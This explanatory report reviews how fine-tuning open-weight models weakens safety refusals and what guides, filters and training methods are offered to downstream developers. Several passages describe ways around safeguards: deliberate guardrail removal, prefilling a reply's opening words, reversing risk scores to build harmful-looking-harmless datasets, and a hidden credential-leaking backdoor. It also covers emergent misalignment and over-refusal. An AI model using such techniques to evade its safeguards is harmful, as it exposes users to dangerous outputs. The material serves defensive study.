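# Education and safety tools for developers who adapt open AI models: what has been tried and whether it works

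## Who adapts open models and what help they are offered

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are learned during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and change it. Developers retrain open models on medical notes, customer emails or a minority language, compress them to fit on a laptop, or merge two into one. These changes can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes by accident and sometimes deliberately. Companies, non-profits and academic researchers now offer these developers guides, filters, tests and training methods meant to keep adapted models safe.

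People often use "open source" loosely to describe open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative, the body behind the standard definition, also asks for detailed information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the recipe for its data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. A developer who cannot inspect the data has to rely on the original maker's account of how the model learned to behave. The maker gives up control on release because, as *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out, nobody can recall a model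 that others have already downloaded.

### Safety training, fine-tuning and LoRA

The organisation that trains and releases a model is its provider. The provider first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, then trains it further on example conversations and ratings of its answers to make it a usable assistant. The second stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. These refusals come from the same weights that produce all the model's other replies, so later training that changes the weights can change the refusals too.

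Researchers usually measure safety degradation by sending a model a fixed set of harmful requests and reporting the share it answers, called the harmful-response rate. Many papers call this the attack success rate, even when no attack is involved. If a model answers 3 of 100 such requests before a developer adapts it and 30 afterwards, its safety has degraded. The rate can mislead on its own because a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score zero. Careful studies therefore also report how often a model refuses harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

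Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset to suit a task. The training software runs the model on an example, compares the model's output with the desired one, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce it. It repeats this over hundreds or many thousands of examples. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, and the software must hold several extra numbers in memory for each one, so training a large model this way takes more memory than ordinary hardware has.

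Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, cuts that cost. A language model consists largely of matrices, grids of weights that multiply the numbers passing through each layer. Take a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It holds 16,777,216 weights, or 16.8 million parameters. LoRA leaves W fixed and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices: B, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. For an input x, the layer then computes

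output = Wx + BAx

Implementations also multiply the second term by a constant. The product BA has the same shape as W and can change every entry in it, but A and B together contain 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 trainable numbers, 256 times fewer than W. The rank, 8 in this case, limits the correction to combinations of eight patterns, and LoRA works well when a new task requires no more variety than that.

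A developer who adapts four such matrices in each of 32 layers trains about 8.4 million numbers, which fit in a 17-megabyte file at two bytes each. The developer can publish that file for others to attach to the original model, or add BA to W and publish a complete new model. Longpre and colleagues credit LoRA and the arrival of open image generators with making it much easier to take part in model development. LoRA reduces the training required by the same amount whether a clinic is improving its summaries or someone is removing the model's refusals.

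A derived model is any model made by changing another. Besides fine-tuning, the common methods are merging, which combines the weights of two or more models, and quantization, which stores each weight with less precision so that the model needs less memory.

### Who does the adapting

People who make derived models are in the middle of a longer chain. In April 2024 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that convenes companies, academics and civil society groups, held a workshop on open models with the code-hosting company GitHub. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, maps the chain based on that workshop. Providers include Meta, with its Llama models, and Google, with Gemma. Hosts, such as Hugging Face, store and distribute models, and some also run them for visitors. Model adapters fine-tune a model for a purpose or optimise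 it for particular hardware. Meditron, for example, is a version of Llama adapted for medicine. Application developers build models into chatbots and other services. Both adapters and application developers are downstream developers, meaning that they modify someone else's model or build a product on it. The map also includes suppliers of data and computing power, firms that test models, the platforms where outputs circulate, and end users.

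Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that the map is simplified. Fine-tuning may happen once, repeatedly or never, and one company may fill several roles. They use the example of sexual images of real people made without consent to show how different parties can help prevent harm. A provider can screen such material out of its training data, an adapter can add a content filter, a host can take down models tailored to making these images, and an application developer can build in detection and a way for users to report abuse. Social media platforms can limit the spread of images that get past these measures. With so many parties involved, each may assume that another has dealt with the problem. Srikumar and colleagues identify poor documentation for downstream developers as one thing that makes this worse.

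The fifteen measures they list include "downstream use guidance and tooling". They assign it chiefly to providers, with adapters in a supporting role and hosts helping to make the guidance visible. They concede that it is hard to make anyone follow the guidance once a model has spread.

The most useful distinction Srikumar and colleagues draw for judging such help is between reckless use and misuse. Reckless use stems from "misguided or uninformed actions", as when a company fine-tunes a model on its customer-service transcripts and never checks whether it still refuses harmful requests. Misuse is intentional, and their example is removing the safety guardrails from an open model. Someone could do this by training the model on harmful questions paired with full answers. Srikumar and colleagues recommend product-safety rules for both, and add that misuse may call for wider defences, such as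 biosecurity protocols that would still work if a model gave dangerous advice.

The distinction is not sharp. Deliberate removal means modifying a model so that it stops refusing requests, and it need not be malicious. Some people do it because they find that the original model refuses too often, or because they study security and need a model that will discuss attacks. Inspecting the weights does not show why someone modified the model. Guidance could help reckless developers, who may simply lack a piece of knowledge, but it has much less to offer developers who already know what fine-tuning can do and want that result.

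### How much of the open-model world is derived

Hugging Face held more than 3 million public models at the end of November 2026, according to an account of the company's autumn report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). The exact number of derived models is uncertain because uploaders can leave out the tag that identifies a model's parent, so the available counts are minimums. Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, listed 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family and 82,506 from Google's models. Together these were about 8% of the 2.96 million models then on the site, a total given by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, and the number of Qwen derivatives had passed 170,000 by the autumn report.

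Counts of derivatives depend heavily on the definition used. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure, possibly because the company included models on other hosts. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a much stricter definition. It counts only derivatives that have more than five lifetime downloads and whose tagged parent is one of about 1,500 language models the report tracks, and it excludes copies that only repackage a model to run on a personal computer. By this count, Qwen was the parent of 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. Llama's share had fallen to 11% from a peak of 44% in August 2024. Advice for Llama developers would therefore address a much smaller part of the field today than it did two years ago.

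The number of models is also a poor guide to how many people use them. In the summer figures reported by 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly convert other people's models into convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Individual users with no declared affiliation accounted for 38.7% of downloads in 2025, compared with 16.5% in the period up to 2022. Large companies adapt models too. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones.

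The strongest open models in late 2026 are mostly Chinese. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the leaders as of September. In early November the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that immediately ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' tasks (凤凰网, *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January, so developers are adapting models not far behind the most capable ones.

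Few developers can retrain the largest open models. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up 5.6 terabytes, about a hundred times as much as Alibaba's popular Qwen3.8-27B. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked.

### The help and how it could work

These developers can use three kinds of help: guidance, ready-made filters and tests, and safer training methods. Guidance includes responsible-use guides, courses and the model card, which is published with a model and describes its uses, training, tests and limits. Providers may add an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that is sometimes part of the licence. In the sample that Longpre and colleagues annotated, models whose licence included such a policy drew 9.7% of downloads in 2025. Filters include guard models, such as Meta's Llama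 Guard, which are separate models that classify prompts or answers as allowed or not allowed under a policy. Test suites measure how a derived model responds to harmful requests. Safer training methods change the fine-tuning itself, for instance by mixing examples of refusals into the developer's data or by limiting how much the weights can change.

For any of this to reduce harm, a sequence of five steps has to hold.

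1. The developer meets the help. A guide on a provider's website does nothing for someone who downloads a converted copy from another account and never visits that site.
2. The developer understands it well enough to see how it applies to the project at hand.
3. The developer acts on it, by installing the filter, running the test or changing the training, usually at some cost in time or performance.
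4. The derived model, or the product around it, is safer. A lower harmful-response rate without a jump in over-refusal would be good evidence of this.
5. Fewer people are harmed. That depends on whether people use the safer model, and on whether those who intend harm can easily switch to another.

Losses at each step compound. If half of developers came across a guide, half of those understood it and half of those acted on it, one developer in eight would change anything, and the change would help only if the advice was good. Evidence about one step also reveals little about the next. When researchers test a safer training method in a laboratory, they carry out the first three steps themselves, so a good result establishes the fourth step only for developers who would do the same. Some tools can shorten the sequence. A protective setting that is on by default in training software works for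 developers who have never heard of it, provided they leave it on.

People disagree about what to do because they disagree about where this sequence fails. Some think developers need better guidance, because many of them weaken a model's safety training without knowing it. Others would build safety into the tools, because even a well-informed developer is busy and tends to use the software's defaults. Still others think neither guidance nor tools can replace laws and action by providers and hosts, because a person who wants an unsafe model can ignore the guide and switch off the filter.

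## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety training

A developer can make a model less safe with training data that contains nothing harmful. All three views of how to help developers start from this fact, and the objective that fine-tuning software pursues goes some way towards explaining it. The software looks for the change in the weights that makes the example answers as probable as possible. Let s be the standing instructions given to the model, u a user's message, a the example answer, θ the original weights and Δθ the change. The software then looks for the Δθ that maximises

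Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Fine-tuning scores the model only on the developer's examples. If none of them contains a harmful request, the score does not depend on how likely the model is to refuse one. Two sets of weights that fit the examples equally well get the same score, even if one model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent and the other explains it. With such examples, fine-tuning does not reward the model for keeping its refusals, and it often weakens them.

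### The first demonstration

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first demonstrated the effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers can fine-tune through OpenAI's service. They used three datasets. Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to discuss images. They trained each model for one pass through its dataset and used the officially recommended settings for Llama.

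The test for this damage used 330 harmful requests covering 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI forbid. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmful-response rate is the share of replies graded 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
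| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Larger adjustments at each training step and smaller batches of examples generally made the loss of safety worse. Deliberately removing the safeguards did far more damage. Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50.0% for Llama. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief on the same work, describes a hypothetical developer who adapts a model for a school app without realising that the training has also removed its safeguards. The brief recommends warning downstream customers that this can happen.

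### Why refusals are fragile

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token depends on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few. Write x for a harmful request and h for a harmful answer whose first token is h₁. Then

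p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁)

Safety training can bring the probability of a complete harmful answer close to zero just by making the model unlikely to start one. The model would still finish a harmful answer once it had started.

Their experiments fit this account. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers forced its reply to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model went on to give a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases.

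Fine-tuning changes the model's predictions most at these opening tokens. When the researchers trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples, its error was largest at the start of each answer, so the corrections were largest there too, and six updates raised the harmful-response rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. Harmless data had a weaker effect on the same model, whose rate was 23.4% after training on conversation summaries, 15.4% after database queries and 3.3% after school mathematics. With a training method that limited changes to the first five tokens, the rate after training on summaries was only 3.2%, which is good evidence that those tokens matter. Shallow refusals cannot be the whole cause, though, because Google's Gemma-1.1-7B opened with "I am unable" just as habitually, yet its rate stayed below 3% after training on the same three harmless datasets.

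Forgetting is another possible explanation, which Qi and colleagues suggested in their 2023 paper. Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, so a fine-tuned model might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao, Lyu and colleagues tested this on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026). For each original model, they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal values that separates the two kinds of request. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions.

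At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A few tokens later, just before the model begins its answer, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions whose refusals had weakened. As Cao and colleagues acknowledge, a probe can show that a model carries information but not that the model uses it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning erases the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

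Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *When Safety Routing Breaks* by copying the final layer's internal values from a safety-trained Llama into its fine-tuned version. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the harmful-response rate back to 0%. Ten examples could hardly teach a model from scratch what counts as harmful, so fine-tuning seems to break the connection between that knowledge and refusing without erasing the knowledge itself.

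A third explanation, proposed by Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, is that refusals are more brittle when the developer's task resembles the provider's safety data. Providers rarely publish that data, so the researchers built their own assistants from plain Llama 2, training some on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the later task and others on the 5,000 least similar. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the harmful-response rate was 44.7% with similar safety data and 39.7% with dissimilar data. With only 1,000 safety examples, however, the rate was higher for a random selection (56.3%) than for a similar one (48.3%), which the theory does not predict. Using all of the roughly 7,700 safety examples gave a rate of 32.3%. Overlap may contribute, but in these experiments the amount of safety data made more difference.

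Fine-tuning also does more damage to safety when the example answers differ more from what the model would have written. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones written by a small Llama model. Fine-tuning that model on its own answers did much less damage than fine-tuning it on the original ones, so updating the weights does not by itself explain the loss. This result is in some doubt because the paper describes its two open models as instruction-tuned but links to the pretrained versions, which would have had little safety training to lose.

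### Which adaptations lose the most

How much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends heavily on the type of task. Cao and colleagues compared general instruction data with two narrower sets, school mathematics and medical exam questions. They counted refusals as weakened when compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Alpaca weakened them in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. The narrower sets mostly changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was mathematics training on OLMo-2-13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. General instruction data plausibly teaches the model a habit of complying, because it shows many kinds of request, each followed by a helpful answer.

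The amount and method of training also matter. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. Full fine-tuning raised its harmful-response rate from 6.2% to 75.4%, while the rate after LoRA was 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, the rate after LoRA was 44.8%. Similarly, Cao and colleagues' LoRA versions of the same model complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after training on 1,600 instruction examples. LoRA seems to delay the damage when the dataset is small. The full fine-tuning was also unusually harsh. It cut the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%, which a developer who checked for lost ability would have noticed.

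In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on questions about telecommunications network standards and engineering. The models improved at this task, so their task performance gave no warning that they had become less safe. After training on the largest dataset, with 600,000 samples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on telecom questions rose from 31.7% to 47.6%, while its harmful-response rate on a general test rose from 11.3% to 27.0%. The harmful-response rate rose from 5.0% to 36.7% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 18.2% to 34.5% for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct.

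Even a dataset of 80 samples, a fifth of them held back for testing, raised the three models' rates by 6 to 8 points. A single rise of that size could be chance, but rates rose for all nine combinations of model and dataset, both on two general safety tests and on the researchers' own test about attacks on phone networks.

Djuhera and colleagues also tested two telecom models that other researchers had already published. One, based on Google's Gemma, answered 88.5% of harmful requests on one test, against 3.0% for the comparison model. Unlike in the earlier cases, this model had little safety training to weaken. Its makers had continued the pretraining of a base model and then taught it to chat using data without safety examples, skipping the safety training that the official chat version received.

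The same problem complicates an older and often repeated result from Cisco, a company that sells AI security testing. Its staff put 250 prompts designed to get round safeguards to three versions of Llama 2 that Microsoft researchers had specialised for biomedicine, finance and law. People rated the replies from 0 to 4 for harm. Between 26.4% and 27.6% of the specialised models' replies scored above 1, compared with 1.6% for the original. Cisco calls the original only "Llama-2-7B" and doesn't say whether it was the chat version. The low score suggests that it was, since the plain version answered most harmful requests in the tests by Qi, Panda and colleagues. Cisco says the specialised models came from continued training of "LLaMA-7B". If that was the plain model, part of the gap exists because the specialised models never had safety training. Cisco's headline figure, "over 22 times more likely"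 to produce harm, is a ratio of odds, while the percentages differ by a factor of about 17.

### Finding the risky examples

Some examples in a harmless dataset weaken safety training much more than others. Hsiung and colleagues picked 100 Alpaca examples that asked for lists. Training on these raised their most heavily safety-trained assistant's harmfulness score on harmful requests from 3.3% to 69.7%, compared with 64.0% after training on 100 openly harmful examples. A filter that looks for dangerous words would miss the list examples, though it would remove the openly harmful ones.

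Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, developed a way to score every example before training. They train one copy of the model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. For each example z, they then calculate the change that a single training step would make to each weight matrix and compare its direction with both:

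risk(z) = Σ [cos(change, danger) − cos(change, safety)]

The sum is over the matrices that LoRA adapts. A cosine of 1 means two changes point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. An example with a high score would push the model towards its harmful copy.

To check the scores, the researchers ranked the examples in Dolly, drew five groups of 1,000 from the riskiest to the safest, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each. The harmful-response rates were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. Scores calculated on this model also ranked the groups correctly for Qwen's 32-billion-parameter version, so a developer could score examples with a smaller, cheaper model. Some of the risk is visible in the text. When the researchers instead ranked examples with an existing model that rates how safe an answer reads, the riskiest and safest groups had harmful-response rates of 59.8% and 5.5%,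 though the middle groups were out of order.

It is less clear how far a developer could rely on such filtering. Guo and colleagues used an earlier scoring method to choose the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, but full fine-tuning on them still produced a rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. The two results can both be right, because Wang and colleagues used LoRA rather than full fine-tuning for their main tests and found the earlier kind of score unreliable. Someone who wanted to remove a model's refusals could also use the scores in reverse to build a damaging dataset that looks harmless.

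### How to read a harmful-response rate

These rates are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Fraser and colleagues put 440 unsafe requests to 150 saved copies of fine-tuned models. They varied the random seed, a number that fixes random parts of training such as the order of the examples, and the temperature, which sets how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of 0.7, the small Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests after four passes through Dolly with one seed and 82% with another. Cao and colleagues found a median spread of 5 points between three seeds, and a maximum of 26. In 4 of their 40 combinations of model and dataset, refusals weakened with some seeds but not with others. A developer who trains and tests only once could therefore easily misjudge which of two settings is safer.

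Rates from different studies are not directly comparable either. In their 2023 tests, Qi and colleagues counted only responses with the most harmful grade, while Djuhera and colleagues counted everything a guard model flagged as unsafe. The test Fraser and colleagues used includes requests for political persuasion and medical or legal advice, which many people would not put in the same category as bomb-making.

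A reply can also be scored as harmful without being much use to anyone. In the study by Fraser and colleagues, one of the fine-tuned Llama models was asked for insults for a family dinner and produced a vague remark about the economy, which the automatic judge marked as fulfilling the request. The fine-tuned Mistral model wrote real abuse and received the same mark. None of these scores measures whether instructions would work or add anything to what a web search would find. The scores are most informative about people who ask plainly and take the first answer, such as the pupils using the imagined school app. Someone running an open model at home can get past many refusals by typing the first few words of the model's reply, whether or not the model has been fine-tuned.

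### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can also make a model behave badly on unrelated prompts, even when nobody asks for anything harmful. This is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described the first case in 2025, after training a model to write insecure code. A developer with clean data has less reason to worry about this than about lost refusals. But code with unnoticed security holes, or a file of poor medical advice, could enter a training set by mistake, and a test made up of harmful requests might not reveal the bad behaviour that results.

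The effect is less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters. Only two of the 12 showed it consistently across random seeds. Larger models were more susceptible, which is somewhat reassuring because most of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models below 10 billion parameters. Stopping the training early often prevented the problem, but it may not always remove the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that an appendix to the replication describes one model in which early stopping only suppressed the behaviour.

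That paper's explanation, given in its title, is that narrow training draws on a persona already present in the model. Two other studies offer some support. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal values before narrow training to predict how it would score on particular questions afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most closely associated with the behaviour in separately trained models. Three of the top five head locations were the same in every model.

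Estimates of how common the problem is depend heavily on how it is measured. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note that most studies reuse a small set of questions, and that the rates change with the choice of questions, judge and cut-off. A model that has become less capable can also score as malicious on such tests. Their benchmark measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Across eight open-weight models and 13 datasets, they found that some models with similar overall rates misbehaved in very different ways.

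## The case for guidance and training

People who favour guidance think many developers who weaken a model's safety training mean well, do not know that fine-tuning can do this, and would take precautions if told which ones to take. A developer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data and sees it improve at the task has no obvious reason to check again whether it refuses harmful requests.

Srikumar and colleagues take this view of what they call reckless use, and think that more open documentation and data could reduce it by giving adapters better information. In a policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Henderson and colleagues warn that customers "may unintentionally compromise the safety" of a model just by customising it. Cisco says that "most teams overlook" this danger. Cisco sells security testing, so it is a weak source on what most teams know, but the danger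 is easy to miss when task scores rise as safety falls, as they did for the telecom models of Djuhera and colleagues.

The basic precautions also take little work. A developer can start from a version of the model that has had safety training, add some examples of refusals to the data, and rerun a set of harmful requests on the adapted model. Ten safety examples were enough in one of the experiments by Guo and colleagues. Companies with public chatbots have their own reason to take these precautions, because a chatbot's answers could bring them bad press.

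Guidance can also help with decisions that can't be built into a tool. As Google tells developers who use its Gemma models, behaviour that is safe in one application may be unsafe in another. A poisons reference for hospital pharmacists, unlike a homework helper, has to give lethal doses. Meta's *Llama Protections*, the documentation for its filters, therefore tells developers to check inputs and outputs against their own content guidelines. Guidance also restricts nobody, so people can support it even if they disagree about how open AI models should be.

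### From model cards to risk lists

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed model cards in 2019. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces how the idea moved with its inventors to Hugging Face, where a card is now a text file that opens with structured data about the model. The sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional. A typical card describes the model but includes very little about how developers can change it safely.

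Providers have tried to fill that gap with longer guides. Meta released its *Responsible Use Guide* with Llama 2 in 2023. The September 2024 edition, written for Llama 3.2, divides product development into four stages: choosing a use, training the model, putting safeguards around it, and giving users a way to report problems. For the training stage, Meta tells developers to prepare representative data, train, and then test the model on both the task and safety benchmarks. It also recommends red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

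In that edition, Meta writes that fine-tuning "introduces additional layers of safety mitigations". Its chapter on fine-tuning lists overfitting, privacy and security as risks, but doesn't mention that fine-tuning can cause a model to stop refusing harmful requests, which Qi and colleagues had demonstrated on Meta's own Llama 2 almost a year earlier. A developer who followed every step would still run safety tests and might discover the damage, but one who was short of time would have no particular reason to think those tests mattered.

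*Responsible Use*, a commentary from the Washington think tank New America, concludes from Meta's guide that using these models responsibly takes a great deal of forethought, planning and testing, and that things may still go wrong. With Llama 4, Meta renamed the guide the Developer Use Guide and added advice on agents and on models that reason before answering. The company's developer site still listed it in August 2026. The accompanying page, *Developer use guide resources*, is more practical than the guide. It includes the industry group MLCommons' list of 13 kinds of harm, instructions for the people who label training data, and the names of public safety tests. Meta also encourages anyone who builds a custom model to write a model card for it.

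Google published its Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with the first Gemma models in February 2024. Its announcement, *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), explains that Google held Gemma to a higher standard than its closed models because fewer safeguards are available once a model is open. The toolkit combines written advice on policies, tuning and testing with software for inspecting a model's answers. Some later additions, described in Google's *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM*, also work with other companies' models. By October 2024, the toolkit's page on safety tuning included a warning, absent from Meta's guide, that fine-tuning "can inadvertently cause safety regressions", and cited Qi and colleagues as the source.

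Independent researchers have contributed too. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and many collaborators published the Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet, which lists more than 250 tools and resources for preparing data and for training, testing and documenting models. It helps developers who already know what they are looking for.

In October 2026 NVIDIA and Microsoft published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models on their own computers. Scovetta (2026) introduces it on Microsoft's behalf in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias) and 30 narrower types. It also covers the problem that Meta left out. According to Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, NVIDIA and Microsoft warn that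 fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting its performance on tasks.

Their first instruction is that, before testing how a model behaves, a company should use a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one its provider published. If there is no signature, the company should record the model's integrity as an open risk. This check is needed because behavioural tests can miss tampering. Markovic describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in a small open model. Inside a coding tool, the model handed over the project's credentials when a particular trigger appeared. A test set would have to contain that trigger to expose the backdoor.

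A guide from the same month helps developers with the narrower choice of a guard model. ROOST, a non-profit that supplies free online safety tools, wrote it with Musubi, which makes one of the models the guide covers. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes the guide's four questions for comparing models: how accurate each is on the developer's own policy, what it costs at the expected volume, how fast it runs, and how easily the developer can adjust it when the policy changes. A second part of the guide covers when to pass a difficult case from a small model to a larger one.

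ROOST and Musubi also scheduled a workshop for 27 October. They invited people to bring a policy from their own work, run it through several safety models, and see where the models disagreed. The advantage of this kind of training over a document is that participants can watch a model fail on their own rules and then adjust it. To know whether it works, the organisers would need to compare the changes participants made afterwards with those made by similar developers who did not attend.

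### A medical chatbot under Google's guide

Maya, a hypothetical developer, runs a two-person company and is building a chatbot to answer patients' questions for a group of clinics. She plans to fine-tune Gemma on 5,000 past exchanges between patients and nurses. She follows the October 2024 version of Google's page on safety tuning. By December 2025 Google had reworded parts of the page but kept the main instructions for building safety examples.

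Google first leaves her to decide what it would mean for this product to behave well, which is the hardest question. The list of harms in Meta's resources would give her a start, but one of its 13 categories is "Specialized Advice", which is what her chatbot is meant to give, so she has to decide for herself which advice to allow. She might let the chatbot explain what a drug does and repeat the dose on the packet, but not suggest changing a prescription.

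Her next decision, which version of Gemma to use, is easier. Gemma comes in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, and Google recommends the instruction-tuned one for most purposes because it has already had basic safety training. This advice is specific and could have a large effect, since the telecom model that answered most harmful requests in tests by Djuhera and colleagues came from a pretrained version of Gemma.

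The nurses' replies don't show how to refuse dangerous requests, so Maya has to add examples that do. Google tells her to pair risky questions with safe answers. Some questions should come from well-meaning people, such as a parent asking how much paracetamol to give a toddler, and others from people trying to make the chatbot misbehave, such as someone posing as a nurse to learn a lethal dose.

One of Google's examples is close to Maya's field. A user asks for a program that takes an ingredient and gives the lethal dose for a person weighing 140 pounds, and the preferred answer is to refuse and refer the user to a medical professional. That would suit the clinics' patients, but it could be over-refusal if the clinics' pharmacists also use the chatbot. Maya would then have to decide which group matters more or build two versions.

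Google says the examples must cover every content policy for every use of the product, and the questions should vary in length, tone and wording. It also says Maya should delete duplicates and keep her test questions out of the training data. But it doesn't specify how many examples to add, saying only that quality often matters more than quantity and that too much safety tuning can weaken the model's other abilities. Maya could therefore reasonably add either 50 or 1,000 examples to her 5,000.

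The warning most relevant to Maya, in a note beneath a tutorial link, is that developers tuning for general capability "may want to pay special attention to safety metrics" afterwards. The wording is mild, given that such tuning can raise the rate of harmful responses several times over, and the page doesn't define a passing score.

Suppose Maya sends 100 harmful requests to the original Gemma and then to her own version, and the number of harmful answers rises from 2 to 9. The margin of error on that seven-point rise is about six points either way, so the true rise could be trivial or serious. With 1,000 requests, the margin would shrink to about two points, but she would still have tested only one training run. Training again with a different random seed could easily shift the rate by several points.

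To judge whether 9% is tolerable for a service that ill and anxious people will use, Maya has to read the nine answers and see whether they contain real doses or vague remarks. Google suggests involving colleagues from policy and legal teams in this sort of probing. Maya's two-person company has no such teams, but she could ask one of the clinics' doctors.

### A safety card for derived models

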